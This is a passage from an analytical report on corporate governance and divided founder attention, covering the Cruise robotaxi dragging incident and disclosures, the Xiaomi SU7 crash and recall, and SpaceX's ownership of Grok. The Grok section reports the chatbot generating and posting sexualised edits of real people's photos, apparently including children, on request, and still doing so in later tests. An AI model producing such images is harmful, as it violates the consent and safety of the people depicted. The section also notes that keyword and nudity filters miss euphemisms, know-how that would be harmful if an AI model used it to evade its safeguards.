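Vogt's staff disagreed about whether the cars were ready. One former employee told Mathews that the cars froze at junctions and could not see objects close to the ground. Another said that Cruise had tested them thoroughly, and that in 2022 it shrank or stopped the fleet over even small problems. In 2023 Vogt concentrated on growth, and one person remembered a target of $150 million in yearly revenue. That August, the California Public Utilities Commission's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023) let Cruise expand its driverless service.

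GM owned about 80% of Cruise. Barra chaired its board, where GM executives held four of the seven seats. GM's head of product safety also met regularly with Cruise's leaders. Even so, GM mostly let Cruise run itself.

### The collision of 2 October 2023

After the crash, Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine what Cruise had told regulators. Cruise filed both firms' reports with the utilities regulator (Cruise, 2024).

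At 9:29 p.m., a woman was crossing Fifth Street at Market Street against a red signal. A Nissan with a human driver hit her and threw her into the next lane, in front of a Cruise robotaxi. The Nissan's driver fled. Exponent worked out the sequence from the robotaxi's sensor and camera data.

| Seconds before or after the robotaxi hit her | Event |
|---|---|
| 2.9 before | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 miles an hour without braking |
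| 0.78 before | She lands in the robotaxi's lane |
| 0.25 before | The robotaxi begins to brake and steer right |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 miles an hour |
| 1.8 after | It stops for less than a tenth of a second, then sets off again |
| 5.8 after | The software detects that one wheel is turning differently from the others and orders an immediate stop |
| 8.8 after | The car comes to rest, having dragged her about 20 feet |

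Exponent thought that the robotaxi might have been unable to avoid hitting her, and that a human driver would probably have hit her too. But an attentive human would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without checking.

The robotaxi drove on because its software misidentified where the car had been hit. Just before the impact, its laser sensors detected only the woman's raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane, and the software classified the impact as a side collision. The car therefore tried to clear the road by pulling over to the outermost lane, instead of making an emergency stop and staying put as it would have after a frontal collision with a person. It was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the edge of the lane, so it kept looking for a place to stop. A camera on the left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs the whole time, but the software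 detected them only briefly and did not recognise them as part of a person.

### What Cruise's leaders knew, and when

The first press reports blamed the robotaxi and left out the Nissan. Vogt joined the online crisis meeting around midnight. By then Cruise had a 14-second video showing the Nissan hitting the woman first, and Cruise's main task that night became correcting the press reports. According to employees interviewed by Quinn Emanuel, Vogt chose the camera angles for the media himself and insisted on approving anything that went to the press. He favoured a four-second clip that ended before the robotaxi reached her, partly to avoid showing her injuries.

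News of the dragging took longer to arrive. A contractor at the scene had photographed a trail of blood and noticed skin on the road two or three car lengths behind the robotaxi, but nobody told the leadership. A 45-second video of the dragging was ready at 2:14 a.m., but Cruise's system did not alert anyone until 6:28, when it had finished uploading the rest of the car's data. At 3:45 an engineer, Matt Wood, worked out from other data that the car had moved with the woman underneath and posted this in a channel with 77 colleagues. At 6:25 Gil West, the chief operating officer, told Vogt and five other leaders.

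Twenty minutes later the senior leaders met and discussed the dragging. They decided to leave their press statement unchanged because they thought changing it would damage their credibility. Well into the afternoon, Cruise's press staff were telling reporters that the car had come "to a complete stop immediately" after the impact, although senior members of the team knew it had moved again.

At 12:40 p.m. engineers and safety staff showed the leaders a chart of the car's movements and asked whether Cruise should ground the fleet until it had a quick fix. Vogt and West decided that the data did not justify this, and Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case", an extremely rare event. He also said it was good that the car had stopped after 20 feet, because its software allowed it to keep looking for a place to pull over for up to 100 feet or a full block.

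Vogt argued that this was the first time a Cruise car had injured a pedestrian in more than five million miles. But one event is too few to estimate a rate precisely. If such events happen at random, one in five million miles is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about one in 200 million miles and one in 900,000. At the higher rate, a fleet of 400 cars that each drove 100 miles a day would injure a pedestrian about every three weeks on average. The engineers were also asking only for a pause. Cruise did develop an update that would have kept the car still, and described it to the road-safety regulator, NHTSA, a month later.

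Vogt and West closed the crisis meeting that evening, less than 24 hours after the crash. Some employees were alarmed that Cruise had scheduled no further meetings about the worst accident in its history.

### What the regulators saw

Cruise briefed officials throughout 3 October. Its staff planned to play the 45-second video and wait for questions. Wood played it from his home computer, which had a poor connection.

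| Officials | What happened | Did anyone discuss the dragging? |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco mayor's office | Cruise played the video, with connection problems | No |
| NHTSA | The video kept cutting out, and Wood once paused it at the impact and did not resume | No |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Most Cruise staff recalled playing the whole video, but the DMV believed it had not seen the ending | No |
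| San Francisco's transport, police and fire departments | The video played without problems, up to six times | Yes, because officials asked |
| California Public Utilities Commission | Cruise telephoned, and the two sides disagree on whether it offered the video | No |

Cruise's staff had expected NHTSA to ask about the dragging. Notes from their preparatory meeting record a company lawyer calling it the "Biggest issue candidly". When NHTSA did not ask, nobody raised the subject. Two employees told Quinn Emanuel that a colleague had said someone at the DMV briefing was relieved that the officials had missed the dragging.

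NHTSA received the full video that afternoon, but Cruise left the dragging out of its written crash report, where NHTSA asks for details of what happened after a crash. The paralegal who drafted the report didn't know about the dragging, but the lawyer who had called the dragging the biggest issue was among those responsible for approving the report. In a second report a week later, Cruise stated that there was nothing new. It mentioned the dragging only in a third report on 3 November, after GM had pressed it to.

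The DMV waited ten days for the video and learned from another agency that the car had moved again. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars because the cars were unsafe around pedestrians and Cruise had withheld a fact relevant to safety. Barra had promoted Cruise's expansion to investors the same day. In a last-minute call to the DMV's director, Vogt made what he called a "personal appeal" and said he had wanted to make driving safer since he was 13. Afterwards he wrote to colleagues that he was struggling to understand why his staff had not volunteered the information.

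### What Quinn Emanuel blamed

The lawyers interviewed 88 people and reviewed more than 205,000 documents. They blamed poor leadership, bad judgement, weak coordination, an "us versus them" attitude to regulators and a basic misunderstanding of Cruise's obligations to the government and the public. In their view, nobody had been in charge of telling regulators the facts. They said the chief executive, the chief operating officer and the chief legal officer were disengaged from that work, or unable to see that officials and the public needed the full story.

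Vogt joined the crisis meeting around midnight and picked camera angles, so "disengaged" is a surprising word for him. But his attention that night was on the press. He left it to others to make sure the DMV understood that a car had dragged a woman, and he did not check that it did. In Ocasio's terms, the crisis meeting directed his attention to the headlines, and he acted on them.

Quinn Emanuel did not find that anyone had meant to deceive regulators. It reasoned that Cruise would hardly have sent the video to one agency while hiding it from another. This is a reasonable inference, but the firm was working for Cruise and GM, did not interview any regulators, and left the question of whether the cars were safe to other experts.

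In November 2024 Cruise admitted that it had given NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the agency's investigation, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* from the U.S. Attorney's Office. Prosecutors charged the company, and that charge does not establish what Vogt or any other individual intended.

### Penalties, departures and the end of the programme

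The official penalties were small for a company of Cruise's size.

| Authority | Penalty | Other terms |
|---|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission, June 2024 | $112,500 | Cruise must supply collision reports |
| NHTSA, September 2024 | $1.5 million | Two years of reports on software, traffic violations and safety measures |
| Federal prosecutors, November 2024 | $500,000 | Prosecution deferred for three years, with a safety compliance programme |

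The first penalty was the legal maximum, Claims Journal (2024) reported. The California Public Utilities Commission multiplied a daily fine of $7,500 by the 15 days in which Cruise had not told it the full facts. Cruise had originally offered $75,000. The three penalties total about $2.1 million, while GM had put more than $10 billion into Cruise. The company also paid the injured woman between $8 million and $12 million, according to Mathews.

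Losing the permit hurt Cruise far more. Within days it stopped running its driverless cars across the United States, and in November it recalled all 950 of its driving systems. James (2023) noted in *Kyle Vogt resigns as CEO of Cruise* that Vogt resigned on 19 November, less than a week after a regular Cruise board meeting. His co-founder left the next day. GM's head of legal affairs, Craig Glidden, became co-president, according to WardsAuto. GM later replaced nearly all of Cruise's managers, and Cruise cut about a quarter of its staff.

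The new managers hired a chief safety officer and began to put cars back on the road with human drivers. But on 10 December 2024 GM (2024) announced that it would stop funding robotaxis and fold Cruise into its own work on driver assistance. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand, and expected to save more than $1 billion a year. GM did not give safety as a reason, but the crash had set Cruise back a year while its main competitor, Waymo, kept carrying passengers, so the crash probably contributed to the decision.

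### What GM could do that Tesla's board cannot

Tesla's directors have the legal power to dismiss Musk, just as GM could remove Vogt. But GM's business did not depend on Vogt, so it could lose him, and eventually the whole robotaxi programme, and go on selling cars. If Tesla's board stopped Full Self-Driving, it would destroy much of the value shareholders have paid for, and the directors hold shares and options themselves.

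GM also had its own lawyers, engineers and safety staff, who did not work for Vogt. When Cruise's crash reports were incomplete, people at GM could notice and insist on a correction. A Cruise lawyer had argued that the third report did not need to mention the dragging, and GM's pressure helped get it included. Tesla's directors can hire outside experts, but they have no parent company with its own car engineers to ask.

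NHTSA's *Consent Order* required representatives of GM to attend the quarterly meetings at which Cruise explained its safety record, so regulators met with someone who could overrule Cruise's chief executive. Tesla cannot send anyone comparable, except perhaps one of its own directors.

GM had all these advantages before the crash too, but they did not prevent it. GM had replaced Cruise's chief executive in 2021, so everyone knew that it could. But Barra was publicly enthusiastic about the robotaxis, which she hoped would help GM compete with Tesla, and it is not clear whether she ever heard about the doubts of Cruise's engineers. GM used its control fully only after the DMV had suspended the permit. A parent company's power to overrule a founder helps only if the parent hears about the problem in time and wants to act on it.

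### Lei Jun and the SU7

Lei's position was closer to Musk's. When Xiaomi announced in March 2021 that it would make electric cars, he said he would lead the car business himself, that it would be the last big venture of his life, and that he was staking his reputation on it. He remained chairman and chief executive of the whole group, which earned most of its money from phones and household devices, and he also chaired Kingsoft, a listed software company. Xiaomi's president, Lu Weibing, handled much of the phone business.

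Xiaomi does not publish how Lei divides his week, so outsiders cannot tell how many hours he spent on the cars. He presented them on stage, answered buyers' questions on social media and was the public face of the SU7, the company's first car, which went on sale in March 2024. This is good evidence that he was interested in the car, but weaker evidence that he studied the limits of its driver-assistance software.

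Lei also controls the company. He owns roughly a quarter of Xiaomi's shares, but his special shares give him more than half the votes on most matters. Hong Kong's listing rules make an exception for appointing and removing independent directors, where every share carries one vote. Xiaomi's other shareholders could therefore choose independent directors against Lei's wishes, which SpaceX's public shareholders cannot do.

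### The crash on 29 March 2025

Three university students died when a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier on a motorway in Anhui province at night and caught fire. Roadworks had closed their side of the road and diverted traffic onto the opposite carriageway. The car was using Xiaomi's motorway assistance, which steers, brakes and changes lanes while the driver supervises. Three days later Xiaomi published a log from the car.

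| Time | Event in Xiaomi's log |
|---|---|
| 22:27:17 | Driver assistance is on, at 116 km/h |
| 22:36:48 | The car warns the driver to hold the steering wheel |
| 22:44:24 | The car warns of an obstacle ahead and starts to slow down |
| 22:44:25 | The driver takes over, steers and brakes |
| 22:44:26 to 22:44:28 | The car hits the barrier, with a last known speed of about 97 km/h |

The driver thus had between two and four seconds. At an average of about 107 km/h, the car would have covered 59 metres in two seconds and 118 metres in four. Under hard braking, at 8 metres per second squared, a car doing 116 km/h (32.2 metres per second) needs

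32.2² / (2 × 8) ≈ 65 metres

to stop, plus whatever distance it covers before the driver reacts. Research that Exponent cited in its Cruise report puts the typical reaction to an unexpected hazard at night at two to three seconds. At 2.5 seconds, the total comes to about 145 metres, more than the driver had even on the most generous reading of the log. This driver reacted within about a second, which brings the distance down to 97 metres. Stopping in time would then have been possible only if the warning came close to four seconds ahead, and only with full braking.

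A warning this late makes the driver a poor backup, as in the Tesla crashes in fog and glare. The SU7 in the crash was the standard version, which had no lidar, the laser sensor fitted to more expensive versions. Xiaomi said the car's separate emergency braking system recognised vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists but did not respond to obstacles such as traffic cones and water-filled barriers, and that competitors' systems had similar limits. The software may have worked as its engineers intended and still left the driver almost no time to react.

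Lidar might have detected the barrier earlier, but no published test shows this. The police had the wreck, and Lei wrote that Xiaomi had not been able to examine it.

### Xiaomi's response and the recall

Xiaomi said little for the first three days, and relatives complained that they could not get answers. On 1 April, the day it released the log, its shares fell by more than 5%. Lei posted that evening that Xiaomi would not evade its responsibility, whatever had happened. In May he said the weeks since the crash had been the hardest period since he founded the company.

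On 19 September 2025, less than six months after the crash, China's market regulator announced that Xiaomi would recall 116,887 standard SU7s. When motorway assistance was on, the cars might fail to recognise, warn of or handle certain extreme situations, which raised the risk of a collision if the driver did not step in. Xiaomi fixed the cars with an over-the-air software update. The recall covered the same version of the car as the one in the crash and the same kind of weakness, but the notice did not mention the three students, and the authorities had not yet published a cause for the crash.

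Tesla's recall over Autopilot came more than two years after NHTSA opened its investigation, so Xiaomi was quick by comparison. This may reflect Lei's involvement, since a founder who runs the car business can approve a fix without waiting for anyone. It may equally reflect the reluctance of carmakers in China to delay when dealing with the regulator. Xiaomi also changed the hardware, making lidar standard on its second car, the YU7, which went on sale in June 2025, and on the new SU7 it presented in early 2026. It must have settled the YU7's design before the crash, so its engineers probably already thought lidar was worth having in every car.

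### China's rules on testing and advertising

On 16 April 2025, before the recall, China's industry ministry called in carmakers and told them to stop advertising driver assistance with terms such as "autonomous driving" and "smart driving". Until then, Chinese carmakers had competed hard to make their systems sound advanced. The ministry also told them to stop testing unfinished functions on customers, to test software thoroughly before release, and to send fewer over-the-air updates. Updates that affect safety would need official approval.

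In September 2025 the ministry published a draft of a compulsory national standard for driver-assistance systems, intended to apply from 2027. It sets tests that systems must pass and requires the car to check that the driver's hands are on the wheel and eyes on the road. A driver who repeatedly ignores the warnings would temporarily lose access to the system.

These rules address the decisions that mattered in the earlier cases more directly than any American measure has. California spent more than three years on Tesla's product names, while the Chinese ministry dealt with the whole industry's in one meeting. US carmakers may release a driving update without seeking approval. The drawback of the Chinese approach is that a company that needs approval for each update may be slower to fix a dangerous fault. No rule about names or updates would have given the driver in Anhui more time to brake,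 but the tests in the new standard might help in such a case if they include roadworks at night.

### How the three explanations fare

A second job cannot explain the failure at Cruise. Vogt knew about the dragging within hours, refused his engineers' request to ground the fleet, and was present when the leaders decided not to change the press statement. This is strong evidence of a bad decision. A clause requiring him to work 40 hours a week at Cruise would have made no difference, because he almost certainly worked more than that already.

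Inattention played a narrower part. Vogt gave the crash itself nearly all his time but neglected to make sure that regulators had the facts. At a tense meeting on 16 October, about a week before the suspension, officials accused Cruise of misleading them. Prashanthi Raman, a vice-president for government affairs, then travelled to Tokyo with Vogt and, by her account, told him about the meeting. A founder with two companies could make the same mistake, and it would be easy to wrongly blame the second company.

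Vogt's decision to keep the cars running stood for three weeks because the safety staff had no established way to take their request past him to the board. GM controlled the board and could have overruled him throughout. Before the 737 MAX crashes, Boeing's engineers were in much the same position as Cruise's safety staff. If Cruise's rules had sent any proposal to ground the fleet to GM's head of product safety, who already met Cruise's leaders regularly, someone outside Cruise would at least have had to consider it that day.

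The Xiaomi case supports much less. Lei led the car business personally, so it probably had his attention overall, but he may never have looked at how the standard SU7 handled roadworks at night. If he did, and accepted the risk to keep the price down, he made an error of judgement. Because he held a majority of the votes, others at the company would have found that choice hard to reverse, and the state eventually imposed limits. The evidence needed to decide between these accounts is whether Xiaomi's engineers had tested the standard car against a closed carriageway before March 2025, and whether Lei received the results.

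## SpaceX, Grok and one chief executive for two listed companies

Elon Musk holds a larger majority of the votes at SpaceX than Lei Jun does at Xiaomi, and he is also chief executive of Tesla, another listed company. SpaceX's most troubled AI product is the chatbot Grok, which it acquired four months before it sold shares to the public.

### How a rocket company came to own a chatbot

On 28 March 2025 Musk's AI company, xAI, bought his social network, X, and on 2 February 2026 SpaceX bought xAI. Musk controlled both the buyer and the seller each time. SpaceX accounts for both mergers as deals between companies under common control, and in such deals no independent buyer tests the price.

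SpaceX wants to put AI data centres into orbit, where they could run on sunlight. xAI also needed money. In 2025 SpaceX's AI business, which includes X, made an operating loss of $6.4 billion, while its satellite internet business earned $4.4 billion. The share sale raised at least another $75 billion before fees, at $135 a share (SpaceX, *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Pricing of Initial Public Offering*, 2026), and SpaceX planned to spend part of it on AI computing.

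Musk already ran all three companies, so the mergers did not give him an extra one to run, but they changed who was supposed to oversee Grok. SpaceX's board, which had dealt with rockets and satellites, became responsible for a chatbot and a social network during a scandal about both. Four months later, SpaceX told investors that it was still giving the AI business the managers, controls and procedures a large company needs, and that many of these steps were "not yet complete".

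### Undressing people on request

xAI added an image and video generator to Grok in August 2025, with a "Spicy" mode for sexual content. The danger was already public. In May the news site 404 Media had reported that X users were asking Grok to undress women in photographs. In August a reporter at The Verge found that Spicy mode made a topless video of Taylor Swift although the reporter had not asked for nudity.

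In late December X added a button that let users edit any picture on the network with Grok. A user could also reply to a stranger's photograph and tell Grok to put her in a bikini, and Grok would post the result in the same public conversation. This made creating and publishing the picture a single step, whereas the user of a separate image generator has to publish the picture somewhere else, where another company may remove it.

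Developers can screen the written request, train the model to refuse, or have a second program check the finished picture before anyone sees it. But a nudity filter will pass a picture of a woman in a tiny bikini, and a banned-word filter will miss euphemisms. Stopping this kind of abuse requires a rule about consent, such as a ban on sexualised edits of real people's photographs. X announced roughly such a rule on 14 January 2026.

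The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had sued in 2023, estimated how many images Grok had made. It drew a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million pictures that Grok posted in the 11 days to 8 January. Roughly 65% of the sample was sexualised, and about 100 pictures appeared to show children. This implies a total of

100 / 20,000 × 4.6 million = 23,000

sexualised images of children, which matches the figure Vergnolle gives. Because the sample contained only about 100 such pictures, chance alone could put the true number anywhere between about 18,000 and 28,000. The group counted pictures that sexualised someone who looked like a child, and some of these may not meet the legal definition of child sexual abuse material.

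X and xAI restricted Grok's image tool in steps. On 3 January Musk placed the responsibility on users, writing that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. On 9 January X limited the tool on its network to paying subscribers, though the separate Grok app still offered it to others. On 14 January X said it had blocked all users from editing real people into revealing clothes. Reuters reporters then tested Grok with photographs of themselves and one another, and in late January it still produced sexualised images in about two-thirds of their attempts.

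Authorities in many countries responded.

| Authority | Action in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Indonesia and Malaysia | Blocked Grok for a time in January |
| Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator | Opened an investigation of X on 12 January |
| California's attorney general | Opened an investigation, then told xAI on 16 January to stop making such images |
| European Commission | Opened an investigation on 26 January |
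| Paris prosecutors | Searched X's French offices on 3 February |
| Irish Data Protection Commission | Opened an inquiry in February into the use of personal data, including children's |
| City of Baltimore | Sued on 24 March |
| Virginia and other US states | Sued SpaceX and its subsidiaries |

The European Commission had already fined Musk, xAI, X and X's Irish subsidiary €120 million in December 2025 over other matters, including X's blue checkmarks, which it considered deceptive. They are challenging the fine in court.

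### Musk's part in Grok's safeguards

Musk was paying attention to Grok. CNN reported in January 2026, citing an unnamed person with knowledge of the company, that he had long complained that Grok was too censored and had recently objected to limits on its image tool. Three members of xAI's safety staff left around then. The Washington Post later reported that xAI's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. When the bikini pictures first spread, Musk joked about them and shared one of himself. In mid-January he wrote that he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok.

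If these reports are right, they support Virginia's allegation that the weak safeguards were deliberate, though xAI says it acted promptly against misuse. If Musk had had more time for Grok, he might well have loosened its restrictions further.

xAI's safety team of two or three people also had little capacity to test the edit button before release and report what users would do with it. A larger team could have done this, though no team could have checked by hand the pictures Grok was posting, at about 290 a minute. Nobody is known to have had the power to delay the release over Musk's objection.

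Musk may have been distracted, since SpaceX was arranging to buy xAI that January and X took about three weeks to block the edits after adding the button. But he was posting about Grok throughout, so his staff would not have had to wait for him to hear about the problem.

### What SpaceX told investors about Grok

Investors in a new share offering can sue over a material error or omission in the registration statement without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. The company also cannot defend its forecasts with the legal protection that helped Tesla. SpaceX therefore had good reason to be specific about Grok.

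SpaceX told investors that Grok's "Spicy" image mode and "Unhinged" voice mode created "heightened risks", including "potential nonconsensual or exploitative imagery". It disclosed that authorities in the United States and abroad were investigating sexual images of adults and children, and that it had lost access to some markets. It also listed a lawsuit by Baltimore and two proposed class actions by people who say Grok was used to sexualise them or others. Apple and Google could remove its apps from their stores, and new laws could force it to drop the less restricted modes.

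These warnings are much franker than Tesla's remark that its fixes "may not be timely". But the risk factors leave out facts an investor would need to judge whether SpaceX had the problem under control: the number of images, the size of the safety staff, the results of any test after January and the name of anyone who can switch a mode off. At the end of 2025 SpaceX had set aside $530 million for lawsuits of all kinds, but the first Grok suits came later, and the company could not estimate what they might cost.

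The board's structure is not reassuring either. SpaceX planned two committees, one for audit and one for pay and nominations, and did not list product safety among the main duties of either. The audit committee covers legal compliance, but it was to start with only two members, both venture capitalists. The full board oversees the largest risks and leaves their management to executives. Blue Bell's and Boeing's boards had a similar arrangement before their products caused deaths. The published duties of SpaceX's directors do not require them to discuss Grok, though they may do so at every meeting.

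An investor who read all this could decide not to buy the shares. The people in the photographs had no such choice.

### A warning about the person who controls the vote

SpaceX also warned investors that it is "highly dependent" on Musk, who "does not devote his full time and attention to our businesses" and may take on further roles. It mentioned his posts at Tesla, the brain-implant company Neuralink and the tunnelling company The Boring Company, as well as his former job as an adviser to the president.

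SpaceX has no key-person life insurance on Musk, which would pay the company if he died, but such a policy would offer limited protection. At the offering price SpaceX was worth about $1.77 trillion, far more than any insurer could cover, and life insurance does not pay out when an executive is busy with other work. A capable deputy is better protection. Gwynne Shotwell has been president and chief operating officer since 2008, but her background is in aerospace. Musk, Shotwell and the finance chief, Bret Johnsen, are the only executive officers, so nobody at that level is responsible for AI alone.

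When the offering closed, SpaceX announced that the banks that sold the shares had used their option to buy more. That purchase left Musk with about 82.3% of the votes, enough to choose all eight directors. Only holders of ten-vote shares can remove him as chair and chief executive, and he owns more than 90% of those shares, so in practice nobody can remove him without his consent.

SpaceX considers five of its eight directors independent, so it would meet the usual requirement for a majority of independent directors even without its exemption as a controlled company. It does use the exemption for its committee on pay and nominations, whose members include Antonio Gracias. His investment firm, Valor, does billions of dollars of business with xAI.

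At a company without a controlling shareholder, a warning about the chief executive helps investors decide what to pay for the shares and gives existing shareholders grounds to demand a change. SpaceX has a controlling shareholder, so there the warning can only help investors decide what to pay. An investor who would otherwise pay $135 a share, but thinks Musk's other jobs make SpaceX worth 10% less, can refuse to pay more than $121.50. If enough others agree, the price falls and Musk loses money too. But SpaceX sold every share on offer at $135, so investors either did not mind his other jobs or thought the company was worth the price in spite of them.

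SpaceX's warning about Musk, like Tesla's, protects the company more than its shareholders, who have few ways to pursue a complaint. Texas limits derivative suits, and SpaceX requires anyone proposing a shareholder vote to hold 3% of the voting shares, worth about $53 billion at the offering price, and to seek support from holders of at least 67% of the votes. Shareholders other than Musk together hold less than 18%, so the proposer would have to seek his support.

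SpaceX's bylaws also bar class actions and jury trials, including for claims under federal securities law. Someone who lost half of a $13,500 investment would have to bring a claim alone, and a lawyer would probably cost more than the loss. SpaceX concedes that courts might not enforce all of these rules. The 2018 SEC settlement doesn't help either, because it does not cover Musk's posts about Grok.

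### Pay that depends on Mars

Musk's salary at SpaceX is $54,080. In January 2026 the board granted him one billion shares with ten votes each, worth $135 billion at the offering price. To keep them all, he must raise the company's market value to $7.5 trillion in 15 steps and establish a permanent colony on Mars with at least a million inhabitants. In March he received another 302 million shares, which depend on the company reaching a market value of up to $6.565 trillion and on data centres beyond Earth that can deliver 100 terawatts of computing a year.

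Both awards require Musk to stay employed at SpaceX, but neither sets his hours or includes a safety target. He can already vote all the shares in these awards, whereas at Tesla he must earn a tranche before he can vote it. The shares carry about 13 billion of SpaceX's 63.5 billion votes, or 20%. Without them he would still control the company with about 78% of the votes, but they make that control harder to lose.

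The Mars condition is too remote to have much influence on how Musk spends his time now. The shares he already owns matter more. Excluding unearned awards, he owns roughly two-fifths of SpaceX and one-fifth of Tesla, so he gains about twice as much from each dollar of value he adds at SpaceX. The two boards are in effect competing for his time, and neither has asked for a fixed number of hours.

### Business between Musk's companies

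Tesla's shareholders voted in November 2025 on whether the company should invest in xAI. About 1.06 billion shares were voted in favour and 916 million against, but 473 million abstentions also counted as votes against under Tesla's rules. The vote was advisory, and in January 2026 Tesla announced that it would invest $2 billion anyway.

When SpaceX bought xAI, Tesla's stake became 18,990,195 SpaceX shares, which were worth

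18,990,195 × $135 ≈ $2.56 billion

at the offering price. Tesla's shareholders thus did well out of an investment they had declined to endorse. The amount is also small, about 0.15% of Tesla's market value. But a good return does not show that the board decided independently. Musk stood to gain as xAI's main owner whether or not the investment was good for Tesla.

SpaceX discloses other dealings among Musk's companies and their directors.

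| Arrangement | Size |
|---|---|
| xAI buys large batteries from Tesla | $191 million in 2024, $506 million in 2025 |
| SpaceX buys Cybertrucks from Tesla at the list price | $131 million in 2025 |
| xAI leases computing equipment from Gracias's firm, Valor | $20.2 billion over the life of three leases |
| Tesla and SpaceX work together on an AI project, Macrohard, and a chip plant, Terafab | Financial terms still open in June 2026 |

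SpaceX says that the terms of its general commercial agreements with Tesla are no worse for SpaceX than those between unrelated companies. Its audit committee is to review large transactions with insiders, and members may not take part in decisions about their own dealings. These rules work better for a lease than for the time of Musk or a good engineer, which SpaceX can move between projects without an invoice.

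On 13 June 2024, the day Tesla became a Texas company, the Cleveland Bakers and Teamsters Pension Fund and two other shareholders sued Musk and Tesla's directors in Delaware. They claimed that Musk had founded xAI as an AI competitor to Tesla and diverted staff and computer chips to it, and that the board had let him. CNBC had reported that Musk had the chipmaker Nvidia send X and xAI thousands of processors reserved for Tesla. Musk replied that Tesla had nowhere to install them at the time, so they would have sat in a warehouse.

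The suit is one of the three that the directors sought to have dismissed in October 2025. It concerns Musk's loyalty more than his attention, but transfers of chips are easier to trace than how a chief executive divides his attention. If Tesla's records showed that training of its driving software had to wait because the chips had gone to xAI, this would be good evidence that xAI had slowed safety work at Tesla. It would not be evidence of this if the chips really would have been idle. SpaceX's shareholders would have trouble bringing a similar case, because its charter allows Musk to compete with the company and take business opportunities elsewhere.

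Ira Ehrenpreis, a Tesla director and long-standing friend of Musk, also joined SpaceX's board in February 2026 and was to chair its committee on pay and nominations. SpaceX considers him independent. He could be useful there, since he is one of the few people who could ask both boards who handles an urgent safety decision when Musk is at the other company. But when each board wants more of Musk's time, Ehrenpreis cannot bargain hard for both. Gracias and another SpaceX director, Steve Jurvetson, used to be on Tesla's board, so the directors who deal with Musk at the two companies come from much the same group of people.

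### The merger talks

A merger would have ended the competition between the two boards. By October 2026, both companies had formed special committees of directors without conflicts of interest to discuss one (Moon, 2026, *SpaceX and Tesla are exploring a possible merger*). Musk said at the time that a deal was not certain. Tesla's committee was considering closer ties in general, while SpaceX's was assessing a combination (EconoTimes, 2026, *Tesla and SpaceX Committees Review Merger Without Announced Terms*).

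The committees were necessary because Musk would gain if Tesla paid too much. Suppose the terms overvalued SpaceX by $100 billion at the expense of Tesla's shareholders. Musk's fifth of Tesla would lose $20 billion and his two-fifths of SpaceX would gain $40 billion, so he would be $20 billion better off. Texas law lets a company ask a court at the start of a deal to confirm that its committee members are independent. After that, anyone who challenges their independence needs new facts.

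The votes would have been very different at the two companies. Musk could have approved the merger at SpaceX by himself. At Tesla it needed the support of half of all shares, not just of those voted, according to Pritchard (2026), in *SpaceX and Tesla Near a Merger*. Shareholders who stay at home therefore count as opponents. If holders of 75% of the shares voted, including Musk with 20%, the merger would need

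(50 − 20) / (75 − 20) ≈ 55%

of the other votes cast. Turnout could therefore have mattered as much as opinion.

Tesla's chair, Robyn Denholm, said at the annual meeting in early December that Tesla and SpaceX had not reached agreement and might never do so, according to Tiarsmith (2026), in *SpaceX Deal Is "The Only Way To Bail Out Tesla Shareholders*. *Tesla, SpaceX end talks to combine companies over core disagreement* (Betz, 2026) reports that the companies ended the talks on 7 December because the committees could not agree on valuation and other key terms. Both committees have dissolved. Tesla's shares fell 8.7% (Inquisitr, 2026, *Tesla shares fall 8.7% as Elon Musk's SpaceX merger talks end*), which suggests that many investors had hoped for a good price.

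The merger's failure is some evidence that directors at Musk's companies can refuse him a deal. The directors had a defined question, their own advisers and the authority to say no, all of which a safety officer at either company may lack. But nobody outside the companies knows how much Musk wanted the merger. If he had lost interest, the committees risked nothing by refusing.

### Whether a merger would cure divided attention

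The chief executive of a merged company would have had the same cars, robots, rockets, satellites and chatbot to oversee in the same number of hours, but he would have divided his time among departments instead of companies. A merger might have removed some waste, such as duplicate board meetings and negotiations between his own companies. There would also have been less reason for disputes over chips and engineers, because the same shareholders would have owned every project.

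The best argument for a merger is that a single board could set priorities for both companies. It could put a problem with Tesla's cameras ahead of a Starship launch, or appoint a head of safety for the whole company. Neither board can now give such an order to the other company. But SpaceX's board already oversees both Grok and rockets, and its public documents do not show that it has made Grok's safety a priority.

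A merger would also have reduced disclosure. Companies have to disclose large transactions with a chief executive's other businesses, but not transfers between their own departments. Tesla's battery sales to xAI would no longer have been listed as related-party transactions, nor would any new exchange of staff or chips. On paper, Musk would have had far fewer distractions, because the warning about his other jobs would have covered only Neuralink, The Boring Company and any new roles, and proxy advisers would have counted one listed board seat instead of two.

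The biggest change from a merger could have been in who can overrule Musk. Inquisitr puts the value of the combined company at about $3.4 trillion, roughly half of it from Tesla. If SpaceX had kept its two classes of shares and paid Tesla's shareholders in one-vote shares at market value, Musk would have had about 72% of the votes, and Tesla's other shareholders, who together can now outvote him, would have lost that power. A merger on those terms might have saved him some time, but it would not have prevented decisions like the removal of radar, which he made after hearing the objections.

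### Duties that do not wait for the chief executive

Three US states have passed laws on frontier models, the most powerful AI models. California's has been in force since January 2026, and those in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027. SpaceX lists the California and New York laws among those that could raise its costs or delay its products.

California's strictest duties apply to developers that use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model and have over $500 million in yearly revenue, including that of affiliates. SpaceX's revenue is well above that threshold, and outside estimates put the training of recent Grok models well above the computing threshold. The company must therefore publish a safety framework and report critical incidents to the state within 15 days. New York will require reports within 72 hours. Engineers or lawyers can meet these deadlines when Musk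 is unavailable.

California also protects employees who report catastrophic dangers. A large developer must give them an anonymous channel and share their reports with its officers and directors every quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company does not have to share it with that person. Boeing's engineers and Cruise's safety staff had no such channel to the board. At SpaceX, an employee's warning could reach directors even if Musk had already rejected it, although most of those directors owe him their seats.

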